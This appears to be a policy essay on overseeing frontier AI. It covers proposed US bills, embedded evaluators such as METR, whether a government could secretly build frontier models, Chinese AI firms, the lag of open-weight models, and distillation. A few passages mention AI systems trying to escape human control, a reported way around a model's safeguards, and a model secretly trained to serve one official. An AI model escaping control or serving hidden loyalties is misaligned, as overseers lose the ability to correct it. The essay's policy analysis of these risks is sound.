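Congress could give assessors legal powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law, that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create tests for frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

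Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but it would not cover the months of internal use before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to bank examination. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

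Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible safeguard against an official with a grudge, but the company holds most of the evidence about an internal model, and imminence is hard to prove.

An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and weights. However, its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves "the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper point out that, because of this wording, a company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty to take part, without violating the ban.

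### Objections to letting assessors in

Companies worry first about trade secrets. Training methods are worth a lot of money, and an evaluator who works at two rivals, as METR now does, could accidentally carry an idea from one to the other. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only a project's researchers know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

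That answers the worry about leaks, but it doesn't justify cutting most of the key evidence from a public report. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants can audit a company because people broadly agree on how to count money. While evaluators are still inventing their methods, other researchers need the evidence to argue with them. METR acknowledges in its own report that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, which supports her point. Anthropic could at least give a regulator the full version without revealing anything to competitors.

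Security is a second worry, because every additional person with access is another target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on itself that year. In March somebody stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a page it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. The companies' record is not obviously better, since Anthropic exposed its draft announcement of Mythos Preview by mistake. Less material has to leave the company when assessors work on its equipment, as they do at Anthropic.

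Outside assessors mostly take up other people's time. Anthropic said an early project with METR needed significant science and engineering support from its own staff. Testing can also be expensive. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out in October that an AI agent's abilities depend on the software around the model, so evaluators have to test the two together. She also noted that different evaluators use methods that are hard to compare. For a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI, desks for six visitors and some engineers' time are a trivial expense. They might be a burden for a small developer, but a rule could exempt small developers, as SB 53's revenue threshold does.

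The risk of capture is harder to dismiss, since an assessor who depends on a company's goodwill may come to see things its way. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. He thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. METR runs on donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of the models.

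The assessments published so far don't look like the work of captured evaluators. METR gave a higher estimate of Anthropic's acceleration than Anthropic had given publicly, criticized Anthropic's February risk report, and told readers how much evidence was missing. But this depended on METR's willingness to be critical, and a company that wanted a more lenient assessor could choose one. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but one of its other evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

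It would help if someone other than the AI company chose and paid the assessors. American national banks pay fees to their regulator, which hires the examiners, so no bank picks its own examiners. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### The five questions

| Question | Disclosure laws | Embedded assessors |
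| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knew first, and for how long? | The company. California may hear of an internal model's risks about three months later, and the public may never hear. | The company, but an assessor can learn of a model while staff are still developing it. |
| Who was told, and by what duty? | State officials and the European Commission, by law | METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, by agreement |
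| Who could intervene? | California can seek fines but cannot stop a model. The Commission has stronger powers, if the EU Act applies. | Only the company. Assessors can warn it and publish. |
| What could outsiders verify? | Published frameworks and reports on released models, but not the confidential summaries | The assessors' conclusions and the fact that a company made cuts, but often not the evidence |
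| How did it become public? | Through the company's own publications, and from 2027 through California's yearly totals | Through the assessors' reports, after the company had reviewed them |

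## Could a government build frontier AI first?

Disclosure laws and embedded assessors target the right organizations only if companies have the strongest models. Outsiders can't rule out that an intelligence agency already has a better one and is keeping it secret, as GCHQ did with its work on public-key cryptography for nearly 28 years. But James Ellis of GCHQ found his proof in bed one night, whereas building a frontier model takes chips, electricity, researchers and money on a scale that is hard to hide.

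### What an agency would have to hide

Electricity is the hardest part to conceal. In November 2026 the largest AI data center that outsiders were tracking was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. It could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. The computers turn that power into heat, so a site this size needs rows of large cooling machines outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* concludes that such a project is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, for example, will cost about $32 billion and had some 3,000 workers in July 2025.

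Finding a data center doesn't reveal who uses it, though. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that AI companies' deals to rent computers are sometimes secret. Epoch's survey covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers*, and is most likely to miss sites below about 100 megawatts. An agency could build a small site or rent part of a large one through a contractor.

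Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of what an agency could train there. They imply that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and runs on 946 megawatts. At the same efficiency, a 100-megawatt site would have the computing power of about 120,000 H100s. The largest single site in September 2024 had about 100,000, according to Epoch, and xAI used roughly that many to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. So an agency could probably hide a site big enough to train a model that would have been near the frontier in 2025. To match the largest sites now, it would need nearly ten such sites, or much more efficient methods than the companies have.

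A government could fairly easily hide the cost of one small site. The site would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at the typical price of about $29 billion per gigawatt given by Epoch AI (2025). But a site like Abilene would take about a third of the roughly $100 billion that the United States spends each year on all its intelligence agencies.

The NSA employs mathematicians whose work is never published, and it could staff a small project with them. A project that could rival Anthropic or OpenAI would also need people who have trained frontier models. Most of them work at a few companies, where colleagues would notice if a group of them left for jobs they couldn't discuss.

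### Agencies borrow the companies' models

The agencies' own behavior also suggests that they have no better models than the commercial ones. The NSA has asked for access to every model, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in a war after declaring its maker, Anthropic, a security risk. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. An agency with a stronger model of its own would have less reason to bring a supplier's engineers into secret operations, though it might still buy commercial models to learn what its adversaries can buy or to disguise what it has.

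A secret lead in a narrow field is much more plausible. An agency can further train a finished model on data that no company has, such as intercepted messages, satellite pictures or recordings of submarines. This takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch. The result could be the best system in the world at one task, and outsiders would have no way to find out.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. Published ownership figures like these count only known machines, so they can't settle whether a government could build frontier AI first. A secret general-purpose model ahead of the companies' best looks very unlikely, though secret specialized ones probably exist.

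### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental work. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies and to give them priority for supplies, but it did not ask for a government laboratory.

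Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* estimates how large a training run a national AI project could fund. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of the American economy, or about $122 billion a year today, and spending on NASA during the Apollo program peaked at twice that share. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would pay for a training run nearly 6,000 times the size of the one for OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, about two years ahead of the trend.

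Private investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of the American economy in early 2026, well above either program's peak. A state project on that scale would now be smaller than the companies' existing efforts, so it could get ahead only by taking over their chips and staff or adding to them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted something like a government takeover. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected officials in Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) summarizes his proposal as a ban on private work on the most powerful systems and a government project costing trillions of dollars. He also predicted, more loosely, that the national security agencies would become heavily involved "in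 one form or another". By December 2026 the agencies were heavily involved, but there was no such government project.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises, including that AI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that a government takeover follows from them. History supports this objection, since the Air Force got the chips it needed without taking over a chipmaker.

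The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a state program. President Trump ordered it in November 2025, comparing it in ambition to the Manhattan Project. The department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and use them to train models and AI agents for research. The department soon signed agreements with two dozen organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The mission could give officials the first look at a discovery in fusion or materials, but it depends on the companies for much of its AI.

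### Control without ownership

A government can direct a company without owning it. The Cairo Review expects Washington to proceed in stages. The first would be reports and tests, the second would be conditions on who may use a model, and the third would be classified work inside the companies and a government claim on their computers in a crisis. The government would seize the companies outright only if those stages failed or a crisis struck. Parts of the first three stages already exist, including the testing agreements, the vetting of trusted partners and Anthropic's engineers at the NSA.

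The government has several legal tools. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report on powerful models and large computing clusters, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A rule requiring clearances, like the one the NSA has reportedly proposed for cryptography, would let officials decide who may do the work. The government could also become a shareholder in AI companies, as it has in the chipmaker Intel. Trump showed interest in this in June.

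Cloud companies give officials another source of leverage because they own many of the computers that AI companies rent. According to The Cairo Review, press reports suggest that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before the government restricted the model in June. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, so it could see a problem that most outsiders couldn't, but those ties also mean it isn't an independent inspector.

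Seizing a company would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's takeover of the steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. An AI company also depends more on its staff than a steel mill does. Its researchers could resign, leaving officials with a model that might be out of date within months.

### One Western project or several?

The simplest argument for a state project is that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Congress would also have to approve the project's funding, which would give it more leverage than it has over a privately funded company.

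Supporters also expect better security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the leading companies' defenses are far too weak to stop a determined foreign state. A government could keep fewer copies of a model in better-guarded buildings. But a government project would still be hard to secure, according to the same work. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and China might tamper with components on the way. Many of the best researchers in American companies are Chinese citizens, whose families Beijing could threaten. Excluding them would reduce the risk of spying but would probably slow the project.

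Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project? (2024), by the research group Forethought, questions whether one project would be more secure than several. One project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks one project's model weights would be harder to steal, but is unsure whether a theft would be less likely overall. The government could instead require strict security at several companies.

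The effect on racing is uncertain too. A single project would end the competition between Western companies to release first. If it pooled their computers, the United States might gain a longer lead over China and have time to stop and test a dangerous model. But China might respond by pooling its own computers. And politicians who had justified the project as a race against China would find it awkward to pause it.

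Competition can also improve safety. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to outside evaluators, and Anthropic checked its own records after the Hugging Face break-in. A lone project would have had no rival's promises to match or accidents to learn from.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitors, the project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models. Fewer people outside it would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as training a model to secretly serve one official. The law could require an independent board or wide access to the models, but a government that controlled the technology could repeal those rules more easily than it could remove a competitor. Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that it is very unsure.

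That conclusion seems right for now, but it depends on the companies staying independent of each other. If all three did pause their cryptography research at the NSA's request, they are less independent than they look.

Winter and Bullock suggest the government should build up its own knowledge instead of building a model. They would spend almost any amount on expert staff, secure testing and flexible legal powers, while putting few burdens on companies. Such institutions take years to build, and a government that waits for an emergency will improvise. This approach would give officials much of the knowledge that a state project would, at a tiny fraction of the cost, provided that companies have to answer officials' questions.

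Several countries could also share one project, as some have proposed. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches the version Forethought would prefer. More governments would see the model early, so no one leader could easily misuse it, but spies would have more targets.

### Companies lead in China too

China's government has more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones, yet the country's best-known models also come from private firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize these firms. It can influence them through party channels, procurement, subsidized computing and security reviews, and a takeover might drive away the engineers who make them valuable.

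Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their systems with the authorities before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Like the rules in many Western countries, they therefore don't require companies to tell regulators about internal models. A party official inside the firm may still ask about those models, but outsiders would not know what the official learned.

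China encourages civilian firms and the armed forces to share technology under a policy called military-civil fusion, but the Cairo Review found no evidence that the leading AI companies are deeply involved in military work, and considers American companies closer to their military. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Researchers with a better secret model would have little reason to do this, but the people with the most secret work don't publish papers, so the finding is weak evidence about what they have.

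China's main shortage is chips, not electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the country's share of AI supercomputing at 15%, against 75% for the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2. Epoch based the estimate partly on satellite images, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends as an independent check on what companies disclose. A hidden Chinese site would face the same problem with heat as an American one.

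### How far behind are the open models?

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. Giving models away is partly a way around the chip shortage. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computers to serve them. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that by giving the model away, Moonshot could let other organizations run it on their own computers.

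*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day a public closed model reached an open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* give other estimates.

| Measured by | Ability | How far behind |
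| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months on average |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

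Open models' general lag has stayed at a few months for over a year, while their lag in hacking is longer. The figures also depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

These figures all start from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic's staff had used Claude Fable 5.1, the model that Kimi matched, for six weeks before its release, as they had used Mythos Preview before its announcement, the time from first use inside Anthropic to a free equivalent would be 106 days instead of 64. That is still far less than the 16 years that IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret.

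Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restricting one company's model matters little when free models are so close behind. Open models are good enough to do damage. Epoch used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in one evaluation. But "moot" goes too far, because a six-month lead is long enough to repair many of the most important flaws if someone pays people to do it.

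### Copying through distillation and theft

Distillation is a cheap way to catch up. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The method is common and often legitimate, but American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes how the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese users. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including patents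 and job notices, and found further signs of distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) presents the practice as a response to the chip shortage.

The evidence that distillation happens is strong, but the agencies' details deserve some caution. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. They also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When Moonshot unveiled K3, Fable 5 had been available for only about three weeks in total, because the US government had interrupted access in June. Three weeks is long enough for Fable 5's data to help with the last stage of training, but not to explain the whole model.

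Moonshot says K3's gains came from its own design. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) adds in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved the model again in October, after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. This is reasonable evidence that Moonshot can make progress without copying, though it may have found a way past the defenses. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that China's embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations.

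Distilling a model requires getting answers from it, which adds to the commercial reasons for keeping the best model internal. If a company does so, a rival would have to steal the weights or the methods, or discover the methods itself. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Stolen weights would be worth more than distilled answers, because the thief would have the model itself, without the owner's safeguards or monitoring.

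### Who would know first, and who could check

| Arrangement | Who would know first | Overseers who would gain | Overseers who would lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Its staff | Employees and the press, because ordinary trade secrets carry less legal risk than classified ones | Legislators and regulators, unless a law makes the company tell them |
| State project | Officials and staff with clearances | Legislators with clearances, and the government's own inspectors | Outside evaluators, the press, state regulators and most courts |
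| Public-private mix | The company's staff, then the agency working with them | The agency, and the committees that oversee it | Outside evaluators and the press, wherever the work is classified |
| Open release | The developer's staff, then everyone at once | Outside evaluators, academics and the press | Regulators and courts, because nobody can recall the model |

A federal project would help Congress only if members knew what they were funding, and in 1944 most did not know they were funding the Manhattan Project. California could not fine the federal government for failing to file a risk report.

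In a mixed arrangement, each partner can say that the other is responsible. Outsiders faced this problem after the Minab strike. A contract could prevent it by naming an investigator with access to both sides' records.

Open release gives outsiders the most to examine, but only after the developer decides to publish the model. Until then, the developer can use it internally like any other company, and it has no duty to release its next model openly just because it released the last one.
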